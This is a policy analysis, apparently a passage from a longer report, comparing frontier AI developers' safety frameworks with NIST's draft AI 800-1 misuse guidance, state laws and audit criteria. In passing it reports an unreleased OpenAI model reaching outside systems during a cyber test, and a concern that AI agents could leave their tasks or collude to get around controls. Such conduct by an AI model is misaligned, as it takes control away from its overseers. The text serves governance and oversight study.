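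Public documents can show whether a company cites the drafts, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it uses them. A company could follow AI 800-1 without naming it in public. It could also do many of the same things without having read the guidance, because AISI and the companies drew on the same small field of research.

### What four developers cite

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework that California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires the company to publish. It is also the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by" emerging national and international standards, and names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. It also credits METR, which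 first proposed the kind of policy that most of these companies now have. It does not mention AI 800-1 or the Center, even though the Center tests OpenAI's models.

xAI, which signed the White House accord as SpaceXAI, names the same two standards in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June. It promises to evaluate such standards in its annual reviews. A text search for "800-1" does find a match, but the match is NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information. xAI bases its own information security on it.

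In the previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the sentence naming the two standards also mentioned best practices, such as red-teaming protocols, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry organization. xAI dropped the Forum from that sentence in June 2026 and kept NIST.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, does not mention NIST. A footnote lists the work that informed it: a British government paper on emerging safety processes, a page by METR, posts by Anthropic and OpenAI about their own policies, and the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports. The framework measures the security of Google's model weights on a scale developed by RAND. Google does link to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a transparency report for the OECD.

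In the technical standards section of its Transparency Hub web page, last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic says it has helped NIST strengthen the AI Risk Management Framework, contributed to the framework's playbook, and answered NIST's requests for information, including one on securing AI agents. It does not list the misuse drafts among these examples. The company also links its practices to several international commitments, including a G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments.

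| Developer | Document | Cites the drafts | Other NIST work cited | Main sources besides NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | No | AI Risk Management Framework | ISO 42001, EU Code, state law, METR |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | No | AI Risk Management Framework; SP 800-171 | ISO 42001, EU Code |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | No | None | British government, METR, Frontier Model Forum, RAND, other developers |
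| Anthropic | Transparency Hub, section on technical standards, July 2026 | No | AI Risk Management Framework and its playbook; request on AI agents | Frontier Model Forum, industry security groups |

The comparison leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, which have also published frameworks, so it does not show that the whole industry has ignored the drafts. It also covers only company policies, and a developer might still cite AI 800-1 in a system card (the report published with a particular model) or rely on it in internal guides.

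The drafts' unfinished status does not by itself explain the missing citations, since companies are evidently willing to cite work that has no official standing. OpenAI credits a nonprofit's proposal, and Google DeepMind cites a British government paper that describes its own processes as "emerging". Like AI 800-1, the British paper is a voluntary collection of practices for developers.

Timing probably matters more. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, ten weeks before the first draft of AI 800-1. By the time NIST offered its advice, these companies had their own frameworks and had begun citing one another, so they had less need of a government document on how to start. Smaller or newer developers might have found the drafts more useful, but the four companies in the table are not a good test of that.

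### What has taken the drafts' place

The European Union's Code of Practice has had the most visible influence on the newer frameworks. Developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, so following it brings a legal benefit that following NIST's guidance never did. OpenAI has assigned this work to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees these risks for EU purposes.

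xAI credits the Code for its choice of four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber operations; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses the same four. The two companies also go through the same steps. They first identify a risk, then analyze it, and finally decide whether it is acceptable, in what both call a "systemic risk acceptance determination".

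The analysis is the most detailed step in xAI's account. The company collects information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and forecasts. It tests the model, builds scenarios of how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. After release, it checks user feedback, incident forms and public forums for signs that the estimate was wrong. A developer that followed AI 800-1 would do most of this for misuse. But the EU's list also includes loss of control, which is outside the scope of the drafts.

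Google DeepMind does not cite the Code in its framework, but version 3.1 includes a "risk acceptance determination" and refers to post-market monitoring, two terms that xAI also uses. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the new version's clearer structure makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. A company can draw a good deal from a document without citing it, and Google may have done so with the Code.

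There is no similar trace of the drafts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI write about threat models or risk scenarios and do not use AISI's term "threat profile". Like the missing citations, this suggests that the companies are not drawing on the drafts, but it is weak evidence because a company can use an idea under another name.

METR's advice to other companies also draws mainly on European requirements. In November 2025, METR (2025) updated a sample framework that any developer may copy and fill in. It took the text primarily from the Code's chapter on safety and security, and secondarily from SB 53 and its own comparison of company policies. METR warned that the sample might not fully comply with the rules and did not represent what it would recommend if there were no rules to meet. A company starting from this sample would not need to consult NIST's drafts.

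The Frontier Model Forum is the closest American substitute. Anthropic, one of its founders, says it aims to advance safety research, standards and evaluations. The Forum announced in 2026 that it would share information beyond its formal members. OpenAI says feedback from the Forum, among other bodies, may shape its risk assessments, and Google DeepMind cites the Forum's technical reports. The Forum can draw on knowledge of unreleased models that few government offices have. But its members are also the companies that would follow its advice, so outsiders have more reason to question whether that advice is strict enough than they would with a document NIST had opened to public comment.

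### Why a citation can matter in law

Until 2026, developers had little legal reason to mention outside standards. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework on their websites explaining how they assess and reduce risks. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, they must also explain how they incorporate national, international and industry-consensus standards.

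Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) describes the requirements for a company that has published its framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish its justification within thirty days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it carries out or complies with the framework.

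Under these rules, a company can cite a public standard to show that it has met its duty to explain itself, and the state can compare what the company does with what it claimed. For example, a developer might write that it red-teams its safeguards as AI 800-1 recommends, with testers whose skills and resources are close to a real attacker's. If it had only run an automated set of questions, the state could argue that the statement was misleading.

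The same rules give companies a reason to cite standards loosely. OpenAI's "informed by" and xAI's "references" commit the companies to very little and would be hard to prove false. A lawyer might reasonably advise against naming a detailed set of practices that the company follows only in part. The AI Risk Management Framework is safer to cite because it is a general guide to organizing risk work and does not cover how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

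#### Whether an unfinished draft could count as a standard

SB 53 does not define the term "national standard." Under a strict reading, the drafts would not qualify, because NIST has not approved them and calls their contents guidelines. Standards in the narrow sense usually come from a body such as ISO, which has formal rules for reaching agreement.

"Standard" could be read loosely enough to include AI 800-1, because companies already use the word loosely. OpenAI and xAI both list NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a standard, although NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance. The main difference between the framework and AI 800-1 is that NIST finished only the framework.

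Many outside experts commented on the first draft, but that doesn't make the guidance industry-consensus best practice. Some of them presumably wanted changes that AISI did not make, and NIST rewrote much of the text after they commented.

On balance, a developer could truthfully cite the second draft as one influence on its framework if it identified the text as a draft. California would have a much weaker case if it faulted a developer for leaving the draft out. A final version would probably carry more weight with a court.

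The drafts also cover some harms that the California law does not. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to very large financial damage. AISI also covered harms to individuals, such as sexual abuse images, that would never reach that scale. A company that writes its framework to satisfy SB 53 has no reason to cite that part of AI 800-1, even if the company agrees with it.

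California allows a federal document to replace part of its own law in one area, the reporting of safety incidents. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply by following that document. California requires reports within 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. AI 800-1 would be a poor candidate because AISI left most disclosure decisions to the developer.

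#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 add to these duties by requiring disclosures and, from 2028, audits. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November 2026.

The choice of standard matters more for audits than for disclosure. A reader can judge a company's framework by any measure, but an auditor needs to know in advance what would count as a failure. Auditors who check a developer only against its own framework face the same limit as auditors under the White House accord. They could use an outside text such as AI 800-1 to decide which steps to look for, like a written record of why the company thought its safeguards were adequate, but it would not define how much risk is too much.

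States have so far based their AI laws mostly on what leading developers already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Developers then comply with policies much like the ones they already had.

Anthropic supports a flexible version of this arrangement. When it announced its plan for complying with SB 53, it called for a minimum set of lightweight standards that could adapt as consensus on best practice emerged. It also wanted the law to explicitly prohibit developers from lying about following their own frameworks. This approach avoids writing immature methods into law, but it depends on someone producing the consensus, which AISI had been trying to do for misuse.

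### How close company practice is to the drafts

The companies do much of what AISI recommended, though the drafts may or may not have influenced them. But their frameworks differ from the drafts in ways that would matter to anyone judging them against AI 800-1.

#### Thresholds

The companies' approach to thresholds is closer to the first draft than to the second, which dropped thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set thresholds in advance, though for capabilities.

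OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyber offense. A first-tier model gives about as much help as public resources do, or gives material technical help with known attack methods. A second-tier model removes bottlenecks that keep small organizations from attacking on a larger scale, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A third-tier model, equipped with tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

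Google DeepMind has one main level for each type of misuse, called a Critical Capability Level. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each one to allow time to prepare before a later model crosses the main level. In April 2026, it added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to catch models that could contribute to significant harm short of a severe disaster.

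Capability levels determine when a company acts, but not how much risk it will accept afterward. Both companies leave that to a judgment that the remaining risk is "acceptable", without saying what probability of harm would be too high. OpenAI does quantify the size of harm, since its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The first draft of AI 800-1 would have had developers record their risk limit for each threat profile, which neither company does publicly.

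#### Marginal risk

The companies also estimate marginal risk, but they compare the model with different things:

| Source | What the attacker is assumed to have without the model |
|---|---|
| AI 800-1, second draft | Existing tools and information, including other available models |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical tiers | The tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, capability levels | A world without generative AI |
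| Google DeepMind, decision to release | Other publicly available models and their safeguards |

The choice of baseline can change how much risk a model is judged to add. Suppose a developer finishes a model that can guide a person with basic technical training through making a known biological agent, and anyone can already download another model that does this equally well. Under AI 800-1, the new model adds little risk. OpenAI would still place it in its second tier, because its help is meaningful compared with the tools of 2021. The model would also cross Google DeepMind's capability level, but the company could count the other model in favor of release, because it reasons that its own model contributes little risk when a similarly capable public model has few safeguards.

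The drafts' moving baseline can hide growth in the total danger. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's prevents this, but it may lead a company to restrict a model, and so somewhat hinder legitimate researchers, when attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere. Google DeepMind uses a fixed baseline to decide when to look closely and a moving one to decide what to do. In practice, the release decision is what affects the public, and it uses the moving baseline, so the company's approach shares much of AI 800-1's weakness.

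#### Safeguards and release

xAI looks for the critical steps in a harmful plan, which it calls bottlenecks, and puts several layers of safeguards around them. AISI gave similar advice about looking for such steps in its cyber appendix.

The companies, however, handle biological requests differently from the drafts. AISI's access tiers depended on the capability a user wanted, whereas OpenAI's tiers rank the model as a whole. xAI trains its models to decline requests that show clear harmful intent, and may limit some functions to trusted partners and government agencies. AISI's tiers were better suited to stopping a careful attacker who asks an innocent-sounding question about a dangerous procedure, because a rule based on intent does not catch such a request.

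OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to model weights, and Anthropic protects its weights with two-party controls. AISI recommended much the same, but this is ordinary practice in computer security, so the similarity is weak evidence of the drafts' influence. Google DeepMind recommends that models reaching its misuse levels have security somewhat above the second of RAND's levels, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It may accept less security if other companies protect similar models no better, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

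Some release promises are firmer than the second draft's advice to consider a change or a delay. OpenAI states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards, and xAI makes a similar promise. Each company decides what is acceptable, which narrows the difference, but outsiders can still check a promise not to deploy more easily than an agreement to consider waiting.

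### Frameworks that the companies change themselves

Companies can rewrite their own frameworks, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of these policies and a model for many of the others. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said the update reflected its current understanding of AI and of how to reduce catastrophic risk.

The change that attracted most attention concerned pauses. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is that a pause by one company may do little for safety if a less careful rival continues. But the leading developers are usually close together, so the condition for pausing may seldom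 be met.

Anthropic's new policy weakens its commitments on stopping development but adds commitments on reporting. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which discuss the threats from its systems, the safeguards in use and its reasons for continuing to develop and release those systems. It shares the reports with its board and with the trust that helps choose the board, and independent outsiders may review them. This is closer than most companies' practice to the regular transparency reports that AISI recommended.

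AI 800-1 was voluntary, so it would not have prevented the change even if NIST had finished it. But a final version could have given outsiders a fixed text to compare with both versions of the company's policy, so they would not have had to rely on the old policy to judge the new one.

California's SB 53 requires a material change to be justified within thirty days, but this duty seems to apply only to the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic's separate document for that law, and may not cover its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it may go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic outlined the compliance framework on 19 December 2025, before any other major AI company had published such plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

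The two Anthropic documents also cover different dangers. The voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of AI research. The compliance framework covers nuclear and radiological threats, harmful manipulation and cyberattacks, one of the three dangers with their own guidance in AI 800-1.

OpenAI made a similar division. OpenAI (2026) wrote when it published its governance framework on 28 May 2026 that its older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond legal requirements. The second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, commits the company not to deploy a highly capable model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI has promised to publish material changes to the governance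 framework, with its reasons, within thirty days.

In August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cyber test, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also tightened its test environments and paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened safeguards. This time the company was responding to a failure, and the immediate changes made its controls stricter. Google DeepMind's April update also raised its security recommendations. So voluntary control does not always lead to weaker rules, although in each case the timing and direction of the changes depended on the company.

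In September 2026 OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning cases in which a model behaves in unintended ways. It did so because no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for such disclosures, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company hoped that others would adopt similar standards and planned to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. AI 800-1 would not have supplied standards for disclosing misalignment because it covers only deliberate misuse.

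OpenAI has asked for common standards more generally. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, it argued that same month that they could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for safeguards, and it named the Center among the institutions that could help. OpenAI may also have a commercial interest in common rules, because a company that spends heavily on safeguards loses less if its rivals must do the same. Google DeepMind argues that some of its safeguards will do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

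If NIST finished AI 800-1, some of these companies could consider it in their regular framework reviews. OpenAI reviews its governance framework at least once every twelve months and lists changes in regulatory guidance and new industry standards among the reasons for revising it. xAI evaluates outside standards in its annual reviews. Google DeepMind also reviews its framework at least once a year, but it lists research, evaluation results, information from industry forums and its own record of following the framework as sources, and doesn't mention government guidance.

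## Arguments over the missing government reference point

A finished AI 800-1 could have given developers, auditors, lawmakers and courts a public reference point for judging a company's practice. Few people have argued directly about how much its absence matters. Many commenters on the drafts in 2024 and 2025 were suggesting improvements to a final version they expected. Since then the published debate has mainly concerned the Center's powers, outside audits and mandatory testing, so much of the argument on each side comes from people discussing those broader subjects.

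### Criteria for auditors and courts

Without agreed criteria, an auditor can still check whether a developer kept its own promises, but this favors companies that promise little. If two developers release equally dangerous models with the same safeguards, but only one had promised stricter controls, that one fails its audit and the other passes. With a federal text, an auditor could hold both to the same list of steps. This will matter more in 2028, when state audit requirements begin.

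Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, wants a looser common standard. It welcomed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 under which independent organizations would review the largest developers. Fathom praised the sponsors for setting one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and leaving the test methods to competing, licensed verifiers. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for anyone to write perfect, permanent rules. The government could revoke a verifier's license if its work did not hold up in practice.

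Freedman's argument is a good reason not to write detailed test methods into law, but a weaker reason to do without guidance, because the verifiers would still have to decide what "adequate" means. If developers could choose among verifiers, they might prefer lenient ones, and the threat of losing a license works slowly when the harms are rare. Fathom itself asked for stronger government powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

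In NIST's second draft, AISI expected outside auditors to help define standards for managing misuse risk and to make audits more formal and reliable. It did not claim to have written the auditors' criteria, but it pointed them to the records it recommended developers keep, especially under four of the seven objectives. AI 800-1 would have given auditors a common starting list, and they would have had to work out the remaining criteria themselves.

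Courts might also use federal guidance in negligence cases, where they ask whether a company took reasonable care. Lawyers can cite published guidance to show what careful companies do. The Institute for Security and Technology told NIST in March 2025 that good safety and security measures can prevent costly harms and the lawsuits that follow them. Without a federal text, the parties would probably rely on expert witnesses and other developers' frameworks, so the industry's own practices would heavily influence what counts as reasonable care. But courts decide cases without government guidance in many fields, and a lawyer could still cite the unfinished draft as evidence of what experts were advising in 2025.

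### An audit of biological safeguards

An example can show how much the second draft would help. Suppose a developer finds that its new chatbot can help people with little training troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that blocks suspicious conversations, and releases it to the public.

Suppose the company has run two tests. In one, beginners attempted a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, and 40% succeeded with the model's help, compared with 15% without it. In the other, a red team tried 20 ways of getting past the safeguards, and three worked. An auditor now has to decide whether the safeguards were adequate for the model's capability. The figures are invented, but AISI described both kinds of test.

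#### What the second draft supplies

The auditor could use the draft to question the first test. AISI called this kind of test an uplift study, and considered it generally more reliable than having experts explore what a model can do. But what the result shows depends on which attackers the beginners represent. AISI's examples of non-state attackers are an organized violent group with some funding, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. A test on beginners provides little evidence about the first two. The auditor would also want to know why the company thought success at the harmless task indicated success at the dangerous one. AISI suggested that scientific and national security experts check that link, and that the company write down its assumptions.

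For the second test, the auditor would compare the red team's skill, time and access with those of a likely attacker. If the team had a week and an attacker would have a year, three successes in 20 may understate the danger. In that case, AISI advised making the team's task easier, for example by giving it more access to the model or dividing the work into smaller parts. The auditor could also ask whether the company fixed the three weaknesses and retested.

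For the last step, the decision to release, AISI recommended that the company record why it considered the risk adequately managed, including that the risk was within the company's own tolerances. The auditor can report a missing record as a clear gap, but if the company wrote that it could tolerate three successes in 20, the draft gives the auditor no basis for calling that too many.

AISI's advice on access comes closest to giving the auditor a criterion. For step-by-step laboratory help, it suggested that a developer might verify that each user belongs to a recognized institution. This company lets anyone use the model, so the auditor could ask for an explanation. But the company may use another method if it explains why that method works at least as well, and it could say that its filter does.

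#### What a Center evaluation supplies

The Center's testers can use classified information about real attackers, so they could produce evidence that the company would struggle to produce alone. They could also compare the model with its rivals.

If they did not check whether the answers were correct, as in the Center's biological test of GLM-5.2, the auditor would learn more from their results about the chatbot's refusals than about how useful its help would be.

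The auditor might also never see the results, because the Center has published evaluations only of Chinese models since it was renamed in June 2025. Each test covers one version of a model at one time. It could show that a known jailbreak defeats the filter, but the Center has not published a rule for how well a filter must work.

#### What the developer's own framework supplies

The company's framework would define the capability level at which the company promised to act and might list the safeguards it would then use. If the company promised identity checks at that level and skipped them, the auditor would have a clearer failure to report than either the draft or a Center evaluation could provide. But the company writes its own promises. If it promised only to reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level, the auditor would again have to rely on the company's judgment.

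| The auditor's question | Second draft | Center evaluation | Developer's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the model help an attacker? | Ways to measure this, and weaknesses to look for | A measurement, possibly using classified information | The capability level at which the company promised to act |
| Did the safeguards work? | How to run a red-team test and what to record | Results of the government's own attacks | The company's account of its tests, if it gives one |
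| Were they the right safeguards? | Suggested controls for each type of capability | No general rule | The safeguards the company promised |
| Is the remaining risk low enough? | Whatever the company tolerates | No general rule | Whatever the company considers acceptable |

#### How NIST could have added a pass mark

Several commenters wanted NIST to fill the last row. The first of five requests in the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) was for NIST to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. The company in the example might then have written in advance that it would not release the model if more than one attack in 20 succeeded, and the auditor could have failed it. The company would still choose the number, but could not adjust it to fit the result.

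Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), most of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, commented on the first draft, which still had risk thresholds. They wanted NIST to include capability thresholds, each tied to adequate safeguards, and thought developers should not decide whether to release a model by comparing estimated risk with a risk limit. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An auditor could check the argument step by step and might well find that its weakest step was the link between the harmless task and the dangerous one.

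RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) also asked for more specific recommendations on threat profiles and risk thresholds. AISI expanded its advice on threat profiles but dropped the practice of setting thresholds.

### Smaller developers

The largest companies wrote their frameworks with their own specialists, which smaller companies may not have. A finished federal text could save the smaller ones much of that work. The Institute for Security and Technology listed other benefits of following good practice, including an advantage in federal procurement and easier access to investors. It also cited a finding by the consulting firm Bain that organizations with an effective approach to responsible AI got twice the profit impact from their AI work as those without one. This is weak evidence that responsible AI raises profits, because well-run companies may be better at both.

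A smaller developer would first have to know whether the guidance applied to it. Schuett and colleagues estimated that by September 2024, developers had released at least 180 models that met the simpler parts of NIST's definition, such as size and training method. The rest of the definition depends on whether a model performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk, and they thought few models, if any, did at the time. They worried that some companies would be too cautious as a result.

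They suggested that NIST name models likely to be covered, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and give more examples of models that are not, such as those that only produce images. Developers of less capable models could then follow a lighter version of the practices. They thought NIST was the best-placed institution in the executive branch to settle the definition, but expected this to take more than one edition.

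In the second draft's chemical and biological appendix, AISI wrote that developers need detailed threat profiles mainly when a model may give attackers capabilities beyond the current frontier. It said other developers can usually compare their model with similar ones already in use. On that view, most small developers need only a short procedure, which they can borrow from METR's sample framework or a competitor's policy.

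The FRONTIER Act would also put the heaviest duties on large companies. Representative Scott Franklin said the bill focused on "only the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The lack of a model text therefore probably matters less to small developers in general than to the few about to catch up with the leaders, which would suddenly need practices that their competitors have had years to develop.

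### What the government knows and what companies want

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage these risks. The government lacks much of the technical knowledge of advanced AI, which is concentrated in a handful of companies. Egan and colleagues also expect voluntary information sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose by being open.

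This is difficult to use as an argument for AI 800-1 because NIST cannot publish secrets. AISI listed information that might be suitable only for a limited group, including detailed threat scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios and information about specific pathogens. Developers could publish the general method, broad categories of attackers and the factors used to rank scenarios.

Classified testing by the Center is a better way to pass on the rest, and the CNAS proposals lean toward it. Egan and colleagues want the government to make the Center its lead agency for AI risks, fund it properly, and prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary methods fail. Their recommendations do not include finishing AI 800-1. But the Center has announced testing agreements with only five American developers. For other developers, a public text with the general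 method might be the only help available.

A company that writes its own rules can relax them when they become burdensome, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its promise to pause development. Egan and colleagues' point about incentives suggests that other developers will face the same pressure. Companies at least could not change a government text themselves.

A government reference point would still be open to pressure, though. AISI loosened its advice between the two drafts, and a future administration could loosen it again. The second draft also advises developers to update their planned mitigations when their tolerance for risk changes, and gives "increases in expected benefits" as an example of why it might. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard because its model had become more useful and still be following the guidance.

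### Whether the science was ready

The most detailed industry criticism came from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group. In their summary of its comments on the first draft, Abbate and Lekas called the draft "an important first step" but argued that AISI had acknowledged the weaknesses of measurement without adjusting its advice to account for them. They thought many of the practices would remain "aspirational rather than actionable" without better technical guidance, and they asked AISI to label the recommendations that depended on future research.

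AISI did this only in part. In a footnote to the second draft, it acknowledged that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science, and that the practices may then mainly help developers make progress. AISI also told developers to account for the immaturity of some measurements. But it did not label individual recommendations, so developers and auditors cannot tell from the text which ones a company can carry out today.

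Egan and colleagues give the main reason not to wait for better science, arguing that waiting for complete evidence leaves society exposed because effective protections take time to develop. This general point about AI policy does not help anyone choose a test. Still, much of AI 800-1 needs no new science. A company can decide who will respond to an incident, promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and record how long its red team worked and what access it had. If NIST had adopted SIIA's labels, it could have finished those parts first and marked the rest as provisional.

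Other industry comments were also requests for a better document. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the practices and asked for four improvements:

- separate treatment of predictable risks and those that depend on context;
- advice on systems of several AI agents, in which misuse can spread from one to another;
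- a way to report misuse after release;
- guidance suited to both open and closed models.

The AI Alliance also commented on the first draft, and later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. SIIA had wanted more attention to marginal risk and to companies other than the original developer, and AISI gave both more attention in the second draft. Industry's 2024 objections are therefore weaker against the second draft, except those about measurement.

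### Whether voluntary advice becomes regulation

Abbate and Lekas also warned that lawmakers increasingly treat NIST's recommendations as a baseline. They feared that Congress or a regulator would turn AI 800-1 into binding rules without considering how hard it would be to follow, and that overly strict advice would hold back innovation, especially in open-source AI. Their concern about binding rules was reasonable, because President Biden had planned to require reports on red-team tests that followed NIST's guidance.

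The Institute for Security and Technology considered the same connection a benefit. The institute expected regulators to examine AI companies more closely and federal buyers to favor safe products, so companies that had already followed good practice would be better prepared. Both groups assumed that voluntary advice would gain force, but SIIA represents companies that might have to comply with it.

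California, New York and Illinois have since passed AI laws without a final text from NIST, and some members of Congress want to go further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, unless the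 government missed its deadline.

A company that dislikes regulation might prefer a NIST document it had helped to write to Gottheimer's bill, under which officials could judge its safeguards by criteria it might not be able to see in advance. SIIA's supporters could reply that a final AI 800-1 would have given Congress a template for mandatory rules sooner. Nobody can test that claim now, but leaving the guidance unfinished has at best delayed such rules.

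SIIA also objected that attackers could use published details of developers' safeguards as a roadmap. The second draft allows for this by recommending only as much detail as a developer could share without making the safeguards ineffective.

### Company frameworks and government tests as substitutes

Some developers' frameworks now cover dangers that AI 800-1 does not, such as loss of control over a model. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) appreciated that AISI had stated the limits of the second draft more clearly, and noted that the draft does not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. The Center for AI Policy wanted NIST to write a companion document on misalignment and loss of control.

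The draft, AI 800-1, is also out of date on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, and would need revision before it could be finished. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked for advice on monitoring agents. In March 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology was still asking NIST to add them to its list of challenges. The institute suggested that an AI model could become an insider threat if it departed from its assigned task or worked with other agents to get around controls.

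These are good reasons to update the draft, but company frameworks do not replace it, because a framework can cover more dangers and still let the company decide what risk is acceptable. The auditor in the example would ask the same questions about the red team's time, the beginners and the harmless task whether the draft dated from 2025 or 2026.

The argument that testing is better than a document has influential support. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who has led much of the House's work on AI, said in January 2026 that the Center's evaluations were "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox" for agencies that oversee particular industries. Gottheimer also favors government tests, and says outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security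 clearances to replace government reviews. He may be right about classified threats, and if so, the private auditors that the states and the White House accord rely on will need information from the government.

A test can find a weakness that no document would predict. But its results help only those who receive them, and the White House reportedly told the Center in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to the Center. A document cannot force anyone to act either, but once it is published, officials cannot easily keep it from an auditor.

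At the same January hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the Center should concentrate on what NIST does well, and that good standards would ultimately "empower the proliferation of this technology". He did not present testing as a substitute for standards. His remarks could justify finishing AI 800-1, since buyers may adopt AI sooner if they trust it. But he was talking about standards that help AI spread, and may not have had in mind guidance on when to delay a release.

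### Proposed remedies

#### Finish the guidance

NIST could finish AI 800-1 without Congress. SIIA wanted NIST's consortium of outside organizations to help develop the draft and look for flaws in it, and told AISI that quality mattered more than speed. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed adding a practice in which developers would check whether their methods for detecting and stopping misuse work, study the cases they missed, and share what they learned.

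The hardest choice would be whether to restore thresholds. The Center for AI Policy and RAND wanted clearer advice on them, while SIIA worried about advice that developers could not carry out. As a compromise, NIST could have companies set and record their own limits before testing, without setting a national one. An auditor could then enforce those limits, though companies could still set generous ones.

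#### Give the Center a basis in law

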